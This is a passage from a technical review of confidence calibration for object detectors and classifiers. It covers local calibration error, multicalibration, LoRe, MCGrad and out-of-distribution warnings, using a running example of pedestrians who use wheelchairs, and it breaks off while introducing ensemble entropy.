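The checks so far require someone to name a feature. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, instead compare each case with others that a neural network represents similarly. Computing their local calibration error (LCE) at an input *x* takes four steps.

1. A feature map φ turns each image into a list of numbers. Luo and colleagues take 2,048 numbers from inside Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects, and compress them to between 2 and 50. They do this because distances between raw pixels say little about what two images have in common.
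2. A kernel turns the distance between two images into a weight between 0 and 1. With *d* for the length of the compressed list and γ for the bandwidth, which sets the size of the neighbourhood, the weight is

$$k_\gamma(x,x_i)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert_1}{d\,\gamma}\right).$$

3. Only cases whose score falls in the same bin as the score of *x* count. The researchers use 15 bins of equal width. Write β(*x*) for this set of cases.
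4. The LCE is the weighted average of the differences between score $s_i$ and outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 if the prediction was correct and 0 if not:

$$\text{LCE}_\gamma(x)=\left|\frac{\sum_{i\in\beta(x)}k_\gamma(x,x_i)\,(s_i-y_i)}{\sum_{i\in\beta(x)}k_\gamma(x,x_i)}\right|.$$

What the result means depends on the bandwidth. In the example of the 10,000 regions, suppose a new region with a wheeled frame has a score of 0.10. Its distance, averaged over the *d* features, is 0.2 from each of the 200 wheeled regions and 2.0 from each of the other 9,800.

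| Bandwidth γ | Weight of a wheeled region | Weight of another region | Weighted frequency of people | LCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 79.6% | 69.6 points |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 39.1% | 29.1 points |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 16.4% | 6.4 points |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 10.3% | 0.3 points |

With a narrow bandwidth γ, the LCE recovers nearly the whole 70-point error. If γ is wide, the 9,800 other regions outweigh the 200 similar ones, and the LCE approaches the bin's ordinary calibration gap, which is zero. As γ shrinks towards zero, the LCE depends almost entirely on the nearest region. It is then about 90 points if that region contains a person and 10 if it doesn't, so it is mostly noise.

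On ImageNet, Luo and colleagues plotted the largest LCE in the data against the bandwidth. This error was 1, the highest possible value, at very small bandwidths and approached the largest ordinary bin error at very large ones. They chose bandwidths of 0.2 or 0.4, depending on how they had compressed the features, because these lay between the two extremes. That is a reasonable convention, but it does not guarantee that the neighbourhood matches any particular group.

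In the best-calibrated score bin of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the average calibration error was 0.0061, but the average LCE was 0.0411, almost seven times as large. The model was overconfident on some clusters of similar images and underconfident on others, and these errors cancelled in the average. In the worst-calibrated bin, the two figures were close, at 0.0746 and 0.0629.

Some of the 0.0411 may be noise. The LCE is an absolute value, so its average over many small neighbourhoods is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. Shuffling the outcomes within the bin and recomputing the LCE would show how much of that value arises by chance.

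Tests on known groups provide better evidence that the measure is useful. Luo and colleagues trained 20 or 60 models on each of four tasks, such as predicting hair colour from photographs of faces. For each model, they computed the worst calibration error in any group, such as people with a fringe or a receding hairline. Across models, the largest LCE had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.80 with this worst group error, although it was calculated without the group labels. The correlation for the ECE was between −0.20 and 0.10. The results therefore support using the LCE to find errors in unlabelled groups. They do not show whether it can find errors in groups missing from the data, because all of the groups tested were present.

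The method also depends on the feature map. If Inception-v3 places wheelchair users close to cyclists, the LCE for a wheelchair user will mostly reflect the scores of cyclists. Luo and colleagues repeated their comparison of recalibration methods with features from three other networks and got similar results, which suggests the choice of network is not critical for common objects.

### A statistical test for chosen attributes

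The LCE gives an estimate at each point but no verdict on whether the errors could be due to chance. Vashistha and Farahi turned local calibration into a hypothesis test. The auditor first chooses attributes *A*, which, as mentioned earlier, need not be inputs to the model. An auditor of a camera-based detector could use the distance measured by a laser scanner, for example, as long as the scanner recorded it for false alarms too. The null hypothesis is

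$$P(Y=1\mid A=a,\,S=s)=s\quad\text{for all attributes }a\text{ and scores }s.$$

The test statistic is an average over all pairs of different cases:

$$T=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}(y_i-s_i)\,(y_j-s_j)\,k(s_i,s_j)\,l(a_i,a_j).$$

The kernel *k* is large for two cases with similar scores, and *l* is large for two cases with similar attributes. The product of the errors in such a pair is positive if both scores are too low or both are too high. Under the null hypothesis, the errors of different cases are unrelated, so the products average to zero. A clearly positive *T* therefore means that similar cases tend to have errors in the same direction.

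To find out how large *T* can be by chance, the researchers draw errors at random from the observed ones, assign them to the cases and recompute *T*, repeating this many times. The *p*-value is the share of these random results that exceed the real one. If it is below 0.05, they reject local calibration. A signed formula similar to the LCE then shows where the scores are too high or too low. In data on criminal defendants in Florida, it indicated that a model underestimated the risk of reoffending for people aged 30 to 40.

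A result above 0.05 does not show that a model is locally calibrated. The table gives three of the results for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier.

| Prediction | Cases in dataset | Attributes tested | *T* | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home ownership | 48,660 | Income and race | 0.0006 | 0.002 |
| High income | 32,561 | Age and gender | 0.0009 | 0.002 |
| Heart disease | 918 | Age and gender | 0.0031 | 0.26 |

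The heart disease model was the only one that passed, even though it had the largest statistic. The most likely reason is that 918 cases are too few to rule out chance, though values of *T* for different attributes are not strictly comparable. The test also loses power as auditors add attributes. In simulations with 500 and 1,000 cases, Vashistha and Farahi made a model that ignored one relevant variable, and the test missed the fault more often as it covered more variables. They recommend testing only a few attributes.

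As a group becomes rarer, the test loses sensitivity to its errors even faster than the ECE does. With both kernels set to 1 for regions of the same group and 0 otherwise, the 200 wheeled regions and the 9,800 others give a *T* of about 0.0004. If the scores were locally calibrated, chance would typically move *T* by about 0.00001, so the test would easily reject local calibration. If only 20 regions showed a wheeled frame and their scores were still 70 points too low, *T* would fall by a factor of 100 to about 0.000004, because it depends on the square of the group's share. That value is well within the range of chance, but a separate count of those 20 regions would still reveal the error.

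### Searching for groups that nobody listed

In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described how a medical imaging model can perform well on a diagnosis overall but poorly on an important type of case within it. They called this hidden stratification. In one of their examples, a model detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many of the patients in the data had already received a chest drain, which is visible on the image, and the model did worse on patients without one, who still needed treatment.

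One way to look for such groups is to cluster images by their network features and compute the calibration error in each cluster. People then look at the clusters with the highest error and try to identify what the images share. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's estimates for language models, described earlier, use a similar idea without fixed clusters.

Clustering fails if the clusters don't separate the group from other regions. Suppose a network sorts the 10,000 regions mainly by background and lighting, into 20 clusters of 500, with ten wheeled regions in each. Every cluster then contains 8 people with a wheeled frame and 42 other people, so its observed frequency is 10% and its score of 0.10 appears perfectly calibrated. The search would miss all 200 wheeled regions, even though their scores are badly wrong.

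Another way is to search over features that people can describe. A model trained on images and text can tag each region with phrases such as "wheeled frame", "umbrella" or "at night", and a program then checks combinations of tags for wrong scores. The tags also cover false alarms, which helps with the missing labels. However, tagging mistakes can hide much of a group's error. Suppose the model tags 90% of the wheeled regions correctly and also tags 5% of the others by mistake. It would tag 180 wheeled regions and 490 others, and 28% of these 670 regions would contain a person. The group's error would appear to be 18 points instead of 70. If only 20 of the 10,000 regions were wheeled, the apparent error would be about 2 points.

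The tagging model is also more likely to make mistakes on the groups that matter here. If its training data included few wheelchairs, it may miss many of them. And the program can only test phrases that someone has thought of.

A third approach is to train models to predict where the scores are wrong. The skin cancer audit by Dominique and colleagues used a test of this kind that Feng and colleagues had developed. The auditors first train several models, eight in this case, on one part of the labelled data to estimate the true risk from the patient's details, the audited model's score and its internal features. On the remaining cases, they check whether the actual errors go in the direction that these models predict. They then scramble one feature at a time to see which ones the result depends on.

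The test rejected calibration in every experiment. On the larger dataset of 10,982 images, the evidence that the winning model overestimated risk (test statistic 127) was much stronger than the evidence that it underestimated risk (test statistic 8). Apart from the score itself, age was the most important feature. Because the tolerance was zero, even a tiny error counted as a failure, so these rejections do not show that any group's error is large enough to matter.

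All of these approaches must separate the search from the test. If a program checks 1,000 groups in a perfectly calibrated detector at the usual 5% level, about 50 of them will look miscalibrated by chance. Auditors can test the suspicious groups on new data or require stronger evidence from the start. If they divide the 5% level by 1,000, each group needs a little over four times as many cases for the same precision.

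Searching for miscalibrated groups cannot make up for missing cases. In the smaller dataset of the skin cancer audit, only 22 images showed the third-darkest skin type and none showed the two darkest. Three of the 22 were melanomas, so the true melanoma rate among such images could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 35%.

### How many cases does an audit need?

If an auditor observes a frequency *p* in *n* independent cases, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. It is widest at *p* = 0.5. To guarantee a margin of 5 percentage points or less, the auditor needs

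$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times0.25}{0.05^2}\approx385.$$

For a group that makes up 2% of a score bin, the bin must hold about 19,000 regions to include 385 from that group, or about 190,000 if the group's share is 0.2%. An auditor who wants the same precision in ten equally full bins needs ten times as many regions, and real detectors usually put fewer regions in the upper bins than in the lower ones.

Finding a large error takes far fewer cases than measuring it. In the earlier example, 20 wheeled regions were enough to show that a score of 0.10 is far too low, but too few to choose a better score, because with a true rate of 80% the margin of error would still be about 18 percentage points.

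Engineers can collect 385 regions sooner by searching for wheeled frames instead of waiting for them to turn up. But the regions must contain people and look-alikes in the proportions found on the road. If engineers film only 385 actors in wheelchairs, the observed frequency of people will be 100%, whatever the right score is.

The formula also assumes independent cases, but consecutive video frames are not independent. The audit of manipulated faces by Biswas used 11,190 frames showing only 70 people. With intervals that accounted for this, the difference between the worst age group and the whole population could have been anywhere from −1.8 to 6.2 points. Biswas concludes that 70 people are too few to detect differences of the size that remained.

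Errors on frames of the same person are correlated, so a minute of video of one wheelchair user adds very little information. A standard correction multiplies the required number of cases by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where *m* is the number of frames per person and ρ is the correlation between the errors on those frames. With 20 frames per person and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 10.5, so an auditor would need about 4,000 regions, from about 200 different people or look-alike objects, to match 385 independent ones.

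### When there are no similar cases

Luo and colleagues define perfect local calibration as a local error of zero at every input that the data distribution can produce. If that distribution contains no wheelchair users, the definition does not constrain their scores. A detector could give every wheelchair user a score of 0.01 and still be perfectly locally calibrated with respect to that distribution. The null hypothesis of Vashistha and Farahi has the same limitation.

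The formula for the LCE still returns a number for such an input. If we remove the 200 regions similar to the earlier one with a wheeled frame, only the 9,800 others remain, all at a distance of 2.0 from it. With a bandwidth of 0.2, each has a weight of only 0.00005, but the formula divides by the sum of the weights, so their smallness cancels out. The weighted frequency is 8.6% and the LCE is 1.4 points, although the actual error is 70 points.

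The sum of the weights does show the difference, since it is about 74 with the wheeled regions in the data and 0.4 without them. By reporting this sum next to each LCE, an auditor can mark where the estimate depends on distant cases.

Luo and colleagues also prove how many labelled cases are enough to estimate the LCE to within ε at every input at once. Let α be the average weight of a randomly chosen case at the input with the fewest neighbours, where cases in other score bins count as zero. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number is

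$$n\approx\frac{d}{\alpha^4\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the data around the most isolated input become ten times sparser, the bound grows 10,000-fold. In the example with 200 wheeled regions, α is about 0.0074. With three features and an accuracy of 5 points, the formula gives about 400 billion cases, which is sufficient but not necessary. A direct count for one known group needs far fewer cases (19,000). As α approaches zero, the bound grows without limit, and no cases remain to count directly.

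## How far can recalibration by group or neighbourhood repair the scores?

Engineers can correct one group's scores if they have labelled examples of the group and the vehicle can recognise its members on the road. The methods differ mainly in whether someone must list the groups beforehand. In many experiments they reduced the error for the worst-affected group, though ordinary training or simple recalibration often did almost as well. None can correct the scores of a group that is absent from the labelled data, and some can make them worse.

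### The multicalibration algorithm

Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea and an algorithm for achieving it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. The groups may overlap, so one region can count as both "wheeled frame" and "night". The algorithm can start from a trained model's scores and works as follows.

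1. Pick a group and a score level, and collect the group's members at that level.
2. Compare their average score with the share that turn out positive.
3. If the gap is larger than a tolerance α, add the gap to all of these scores, keeping them between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat until no group has a gap larger than α at any score level. Combinations with very few cases don't count.

The 10,000 regions all score 0.10. The algorithm checks three groups with a tolerance of 0.05: all regions, regions with a wheeled frame, and regions at night. The group of all regions passes because 10% contain a person. Of the 200 wheeled regions, 80% contain a person, so the algorithm raises their scores to 0.80. The other 9,800 regions stay at 0.10 because 8.6% contain a person, which is within the tolerance. At a threshold of 0.3, the planner now receives the 200 wheeled regions.

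The wheeled regions are now the only ones scored 0.80, which lets the algorithm find finer errors. Suppose that 100 of them come from night images and contain 65 people, while the 100 daytime ones contain 95. The night group has a frequency of 65% at this score, so the algorithm lowers its scores to 0.65. It then raises the rest to 0.95. This corrects the scores for wheeled frames at night even though nobody listed that combination as a group.

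### Why it stops

Each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities. Let *D* be the sum of $(q_i-s_i)^2$ over all cases, where $q_i$ is the true probability and $s_i$ the score. If the algorithm shifts *n* scores by their average gap δ, then *D* falls by

$$2\delta\cdot n\delta-n\delta^2=n\delta^2.$$

In the example, *D* starts at 100, and the first step removes 200 × 0.70² = 98. Correcting one group can disturb an overlapping group, which the algorithm may then have to correct again. But *D* falls with each step and can't go below zero. Each step removes at least a fixed amount because the algorithm ignores small gaps and very small combinations, so the number of steps is limited. With score levels of width α, the limit grows in proportion to $1/(\alpha^4\gamma)$, where γ is the smallest group's share of the population.

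Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. If the algorithm changes a model's scores a lot, it reduces their squared error, as long as there is enough data for the measured frequencies to be close to the true ones.

### Recognising the group on the road

The algorithm learns its corrections from labelled data, and the vehicle has to apply them to new images. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes a simple method that stores every correction in a list and replays the list on each new case. The vehicle must therefore be able to determine which groups each region belongs to.

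Mistakes in recognising the group weaken the repair. With the imperfect tagging model from the previous section, only 28% of the tagged regions contain a person, so the algorithm raises their scores to 0.28. At a threshold of 0.3, the software would still discard every tagged region, including those containing 144 of the 160 people with a wheeled frame.

### What multicalibration costs

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the number of labelled cases needed is at most proportional to

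$$\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}.$$

Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the bound on the amount of data needed. The bound grows about 32-fold if the smallest group becomes ten times rarer, and 45-fold if the tolerance is halved.

These are worst-case figures, and counting cases in one known group takes far less data. The algorithm needs part of the extra data because each correction changes which cases share a score level. Its later checks therefore depend on earlier results, and reusing the same data can make chance patterns look real. The algorithm limits this problem by adding controlled noise to the results, a technique from privacy research.

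Later methods need less data in theory. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) reports that the best possible data requirement grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$, where ε is the permitted error, compared with at least $1/\varepsilon^4$ for the usual approach of repeated corrections. However, the paper's definition multiplies a group's error by the group's share of the population before comparing it with ε. The 70-point error on the wheeled regions counts as 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.014, so the uncorrected scores would pass a limit of 0.02. Guaranteeing an error below 5 points in a group that makes up 2% of the data would take ε = 0.001, for which $1/\varepsilon^3$ is a billion.

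The original algorithm checks every group, so its computing time grows in proportion to the number of groups. If the groups have a simple structure, a learning algorithm may be able to find the badly scored ones without checking them all. For arbitrary collections of groups, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, computing time must grow to some extent with the number of groups.

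### Correcting by box size and position

A detector outputs the position and size of every box, so engineers can make a correction depend on them without any group labels. Küppers and colleagues did this in the same 2020 paper that measured calibration by position and size. They extended histogram binning and Platt scaling so that two boxes with the same score can receive different corrections if they differ in size or position. They reported that these corrections outperformed methods based on the score alone and gave reliable scores across positions and sizes. This is the most direct evidence that local recalibration works for detectors, although the images showed everyday objects rather than traffic.

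Box shape identifies wheelchair users only roughly. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 regions have low, wide boxes, including all 200 wheeled ones, and that 8.6% of the other 800 contain a person, which is the usual rate. Then 23% of the low, wide boxes contain a person. A correction by shape would raise the wheeled regions' score from 0.10 to 0.23, still below the threshold of 0.3.

Finer divisions would help, but they leave too little data in each bin. Dividing the score, width and height into eight ranges each gives 512 bins, so 10,000 boxes would average about 20 per bin.

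### LoRe: using the outcomes of similar cases

Luo and colleagues also developed a repair, called local recalibration or LoRe, from their measure of local calibration error. It replaces the score of an input *x* with the weighted share of correct predictions among labelled cases in the same score bin:

$$s'(x)=\frac{\sum_{i\in\beta(x)}k_\gamma(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_{i\in\beta(x)}k_\gamma(x,x_i)}.$$

The symbols mean the same as in the local calibration error, so cases whose network features are closer to those of *x* get more weight. LoRe needs features that place similar cases close together and labelled cases to compare with each new input, but it does not need group labels or a list of groups.

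How much LoRe can repair the scores depends on its bandwidth γ. The new wheeled region in the previous section would get a score of 0.80 with a bandwidth of 0.2, 0.39 with 0.5 and 0.16 with 1. At a threshold of 0.3, the region would be reported with the first two bandwidths but not with the third. With a very wide bandwidth, LoRe becomes histogram binning, and with a very narrow one, its score is just the outcome of the nearest case, 0 or 1.

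Luo and colleagues tested LoRe in four settings and measured the largest calibration error in any score bin of any group. The table shows results for the first two settings, with features compressed by t-SNE.

| Prediction | Groups | No correction | Histogram binning | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a neighbourhood's crime rate is above the median | Largest racial group in the neighbourhood | 0.588 | 0.515 | 0.351 |
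| Hair colour in photographs of faces | Hair type | 0.407 | 0.218 | 0.165 |

In the third setting, the task was to predict hair type, and the groups were defined by hair colour. The worst-group error was 0.446 without correction and 0.268 with histogram binning, and LoRe lowered it further. In the fourth, the task was to predict whether a defendant would commit another violent crime, the groups were defined by race, and LoRe's error was 0.215. Averaged over the four settings, LoRe halved the uncorrected error and was 24% better than the best method without local information.

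LoRe also did better than recalibrating each group separately, although it had no group labels. In the first setting, per-group temperature scaling gave an error of 0.423 and per-group histogram binning gave 0.542. A likely reason is that the researchers had only 500 neighbourhoods for validation, which left few examples for some of the five groups.

The absolute errors are less informative than the comparison between methods. The first setting's test set also had 500 neighbourhoods. With five groups and the researchers' usual 15 score bins, each combination of group and bin would contain fewer than seven neighbourhoods on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a large error in some combination by chance.

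Overall calibration did not always improve. In the first setting the ECE fell from 15.1% to 3.5%, but it rose from 1.8% to 2.8% in the second and from 1.1% to 2.6% in the third.

The researchers also simulated decisions on ImageNet photographs, with a penalty of *w* for a wrong answer and a smaller penalty of *u* for answering "unsure". A calibrated model does best by answering only when its confidence exceeds 1 − *u*/*w*, which is 0.9 when *w* is ten times *u*. LoRe gave the best results over a wide range of penalty ratios.

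### Similarity weights and clusters

Wagstaff and Dietterich's similarity-weighted calibration follows a similar principle, giving labelled cases more weight the more they resemble the new case. A second version first measures how much the true probabilities vary among cases with similar scores, then uses this to select which labelled cases count. Neither version needs group labels. The improvements were larger where there was more of this hidden variation, and with enough calibration data the methods generally beat those that use only the score. A simpler correction may therefore be better when the calibration set is small.

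Comparing every new input with a large stored dataset may take more time than a vehicle has. Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025), in *Clustered Calibration*, store only a few cluster centres. They sort labelled cases by their features into clusters, four by default, and fit a separate correction, such as Platt scaling, for each cluster. A penalty keeps each correction close to the one for the whole population unless the cluster's data clearly support a different one. A new case gets a mixture of the corrections, weighted towards nearby clusters.

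The researchers tested the method with models for tabular data, such as medical and financial records. The best clustered method had a lower log loss than the best standard one in all 36 combinations of dataset and model size, but the median improvement was only 0.24%. Ordinary Platt scaling cut the average log loss over the six datasets from 0.3756 to 0.2998, and the best clustered version cut it to 0.2983. The gains were less consistent on images and text.

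Clustering also did not reliably reduce local calibration error. For Platt scaling, this error was 0.577 without clusters, 0.573 with clusters based on cases' paths through the model's decision trees, and 0.662 with clusters based on each feature's contribution to a prediction.

Recalibrating within clusters this broad would do little to correct a rare group's scores. If the 10,000 regions fell into four equal clusters and one contained all the wheeled regions, 14% of that cluster would be people, so recalibration would raise the wheeled regions' score from 0.10 to at most 0.14.

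Lavi and colleagues also tested LoRe, which did worse than ordinary Platt scaling on log loss (0.3256) and slightly worse on local calibration error (0.587). But they describe LoRe as finding neighbours by the model's output scores, whereas Luo and colleagues' original method also uses network features. If Lavi and colleagues implemented LoRe as they describe it, we can infer little about the original method from their results.

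They also warn against judging local corrections by the ECE. Suppose two equally large groups have true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a model gives everyone a score of 0.5. The ECE is zero. If a correction changes the scores to 0.6 and 0.4, every score moves closer to its group's true probability and the log loss falls from 0.693 to 0.632, but the ECE rises to 0.1.

### When ordinary training already comes close

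*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of multicalibration with simpler alternatives. It covers more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms on five tabular, two language and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups.

On tabular data, multicalibration gave no statistically significant improvement for simple neural networks. More generally, models that were well calibrated overall also tended to be well calibrated within the groups. The table shows the highest calibration error in any group, measured by a smoothed ECE.

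| Data and model | No correction | Original multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical visits, neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Medical visits, support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.218 |
| Medical visits, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| Toxic comments, language model | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Product reviews, neural network | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

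The support vector machine and naive Bayes are older kinds of classifier whose scores are often poorly calibrated, so there was more to correct. On the medical data, the multicalibration algorithm gave the same 0.104 for every kind of model, probably because the selected setting reserved all the training data for the correction and left none to train the original model. Accuracy fell from 86.4% for the neural network to 83.5%, hardly better than predicting "no" for everyone.

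Reserving more training data for the correction can reduce worst-group error but also lower accuracy. On mortgage applications, the neural network's worst-group error was lowest when the researchers set aside 40% of the training data, but its accuracy was highest when they set aside 10%. The difference in accuracy was about 2 percentage points.

The results were better for large models on images and text. Multicalibration reduced the worst-group error in five of the six cases. The best result was for a model that looks for cancer in tissue images, where the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression also helped in four of the six cases and did better than multicalibration on the toxic comments. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying such standard methods first, because multicalibration needs careful tuning and can take hours.

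In theory, ordinary training can be enough. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) explains that correcting a badly scored group lowers the loss but requires a more complex model. If a large network has already reached the lowest loss it can, it has no such corrections left within its capacity. This result covers groups that a smaller network could recognise, but Globus-Harris and Livni Navon point out that it does not specify how much smaller.

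The argument is weaker for rare groups, because correcting their scores barely changes the loss. For the 200 wheeled regions, the correction lowers the Brier score by 0.0098. If the group were a hundred times rarer, the reduction would be about 0.0001, which training could easily miss. For a group absent from the training data, the reduction would be zero.

Hansen and colleagues included only groups that made up more than 0.5% of a dataset, because smaller groups make the algorithms overfit. If one pedestrian in 2,000 uses a wheelchair, wheelchair users make up 0.05% of pedestrians, a tenth of that threshold. The study also tested classifiers rather than detectors. It therefore supports relying on ordinary training for common groups, but not for pedestrians who use wheelchairs.

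### Multicalibration in use at Meta

The largest deployment so far points to greater benefits. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. Engineers specify features, such as age and country, instead of a list of groups. A set of decision trees uses these features and the current score to predict how to correct the score. The method then repeats this with the corrected score until another round no longer helps on held-out data.

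In live tests, 24 of 27 models did significantly better with MCGrad than with Platt scaling. On another platform, MCGrad reduced the ECE of 86% of 120 models. Tax and colleagues conclude that their experience contradicts Hansen and colleagues, because isotonic regression did not match MCGrad's gains and better multicalibration did not reduce predictive performance.

Dataset size may explain part of the disagreement. Tax and colleagues' public datasets had up to 3.2 million cases, while Hansen and colleagues' tabular datasets had at most about 200,000. On the dataset of medical visits, which both studies used and which has only about 11,000 cases, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error by just 2.8%. Tax and colleagues also use a different measure, the strength of the statistical evidence for an error, which grows with the number of cases even if the error stays the same size.

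One of MCGrad's safeguards makes rare groups with low scores hard to correct. To prevent overfitting, the method splits off a subset of cases only if their values of *s*(1 − *s*) add up to at least 20. The 200 wheeled regions, with scores of 0.10, contribute 0.09 each and reach only 18, so the first tree could not separate them. At a score of 0.01, a group would need about 2,000 labelled regions before the method could split it off.

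MCGrad made some models worse. In a second round of 65 models, it raised the ECE by 26% or more for the worst-affected tenth. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the failures and traced most to mistakes in setting up the data, such as using training and test data from different populations. They have not tested the method on images, and they warn that it can do harm when the population changes.

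### When the labelled data lack the group

Multicalibration does protect against changes in how common a corrected group is. Suppose wheeled regions rise from 2% to 20% of all regions that originally scored 0.10. People now appear in 23% of these regions overall, so the old score is 13 points too low on average. The multicalibrated scores of 0.80 for the wheeled regions and 0.10 for the others remain within the tolerance, because the change only gives more weight to a group that the algorithm has already corrected. If the labelled data had contained no wheeled regions, this protection would not cover them, because reweighting data cannot add a missing group.

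In that case, the algorithm has no observed frequency to compare with the scores, so it cannot detect errors in them. The bound on the amount of data grows without limit as γ approaches zero. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a group with too few examples may get no meaningful guarantee.

Recalibration can still change the scores of a group absent from the data, because corrections learned from other objects may apply to it. Suppose the collection includes the group "any wheel visible", and the labelled regions in this group are mostly carts and parked bicycles. If only 5% of the regions scoring 0.50 contain a person, the algorithm lowers their score to 0.05. On the road, a wheelchair user who scored 0.50 would also be lowered to 0.05, which is below the threshold.

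LoRe has a different weakness, which comes from dividing by the sum of the weights. Suppose a new input's only two neighbours in the score bin are at distances 10 and 11, scaled so that the weights are $e^{-10}$ and $e^{-11}$, or about 0.000045 and 0.000017. The nearer one's share of the total is

$$\frac{e^{-10}}{e^{-10}+e^{-11}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}\approx 0.73.$$

The farther neighbour's share is 27%. The shares would be the same if the neighbours were at distances 0 and 1. If the nearer neighbour is a shopping trolley and the farther one is a pedestrian, LoRe outputs a score of 0.27, whether the two closely resemble the new image or look nothing like it. The detector might have recognised a person's head and shoulders in the new image and given a score of 0.7, but LoRe would replace that with 0.27.

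The next table compares the methods on a wheeled region with an original score of 0.10, using the assumptions from the earlier examples. The last column gives the results when the labelled data contain only the 9,800 other regions.

| Method | New score with 200 wheeled regions in the data | New score with none |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | 0.10 | 0.086 |
| Clustered calibration, four equal clusters | at most 0.14 | 0.086 |
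| Correction by box shape | 0.23 | 0.086 |
| LoRe, bandwidth 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.086 |
| Multicalibration, tolerance 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

When labelled examples are available, the choice of method determines whether the vehicle's planner receives a box for the wheelchair user. Without them, no method raises the score, and four of the five lower it slightly. Engineers could make LoRe keep the detector's original score when the neighbours' total weight is very small. This would stop LoRe from overriding a correct score, but it would also leave a wrong one uncorrected.

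## Can a detector tell that it lacks data about what it sees?

When the labelled data contain no wheelchair users, recalibration can't correct the confidence scores for them. A warning that a score has no relevant data behind it would still help, because the vehicle could slow down or wait for a clearer view. Researchers have built such warnings from the disagreement between several networks and from the distance between a new image and the training images. These warnings work well for objects that look very different from the training data, but they are much less reliable for people who resemble something in it. Most of them also cover only objects that the detector has already drawn a box around.

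### Two meanings of a score of 0.5

A score of 0.5 can reflect either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, and a count of similar cases can separate the two.

Suppose engineers have *n* labelled cases that resemble a new one, and *k* of them show a person. If the engineers start with a uniform prior, which treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, Bayes' rule gives (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) as the estimated probability that the new case shows a person, along with a range of plausible values.

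| Similar cases | People among them | Estimate | 95% range for the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.025 to 0.975 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.91 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.23 to 0.77 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

With 100 cases the range is narrow, and more cases of the same kind would only narrow it around 0.5. The calculation returns the prior when there are no cases. If the engineers had assumed that 10% of unfamiliar shapes are people, the first estimate would be 0.10 instead, again without evidence.

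Many warning methods ignore this distinction and treat low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how well low confidence separates images of unknown classes from familiar but ambiguous images. The ambiguous images were ImageNet photographs that show several things at once and so have more than one correct label. The measure was the AUROC, which is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a stronger warning than a random familiar one. It was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

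### Counting nearby cases

Street images never repeat exactly, so the count has to come from similar cases, each weighted by its similarity. Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2025), in *Multiclass Local Calibration With the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, use an effective number of neighbours. For cases with weights $w_i$ it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

A hundred cases with equal weights give 100, and a single case with nearly all the weight gives about 1. The number indicates how much a local average will vary by chance. It doesn't indicate whether the neighbours are close, because a hundred equally tiny weights also give 100. Barbera and colleagues account for distance in a separate term of their error bound.

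The wheeled region from the LoRe example, with a bandwidth of 0.2, shows why this matters. In the last two columns, each weight counts as a fraction of a case added to the uniform prior.

| Labelled data | Effective number of neighbours | Sum of weights | LoRe's score | Estimate with the prior | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the 200 wheeled regions | 202 | 74 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 to 0.87 |
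| Without them | 9,800 | 0.4 | 0.086 | 0.42 | 0.02 to 0.93 |

Removing every relevant case raises the effective number of neighbours from 202 to 9,800, even though the range returns almost to the prior. The sum of the weights is therefore the count to use to judge a lack of data, as with the LCE.

At a threshold of 0.3, an estimate of 0.42 would give the planner a box for the wheelchair user, but also for every plastic bag and fallen branch without close neighbours in the data. The calculation also assumes that the distances reflect how similar objects are. If the network's features put the wheelchair user next to parked bicycles, the sum of the weights will be large and the calculation will give a narrow range around the wrong value.

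### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same data, usually from different random starting weights. The training loss pushes them towards the same scores on images like those in the training data. On other images their scores may differ, and engineers can use the disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

The usual calculation is based on entropy, which for a yes-or-no score *s* is

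$$H(s)=-s\log_2 s-(1-s)\log_2(1-s).$$

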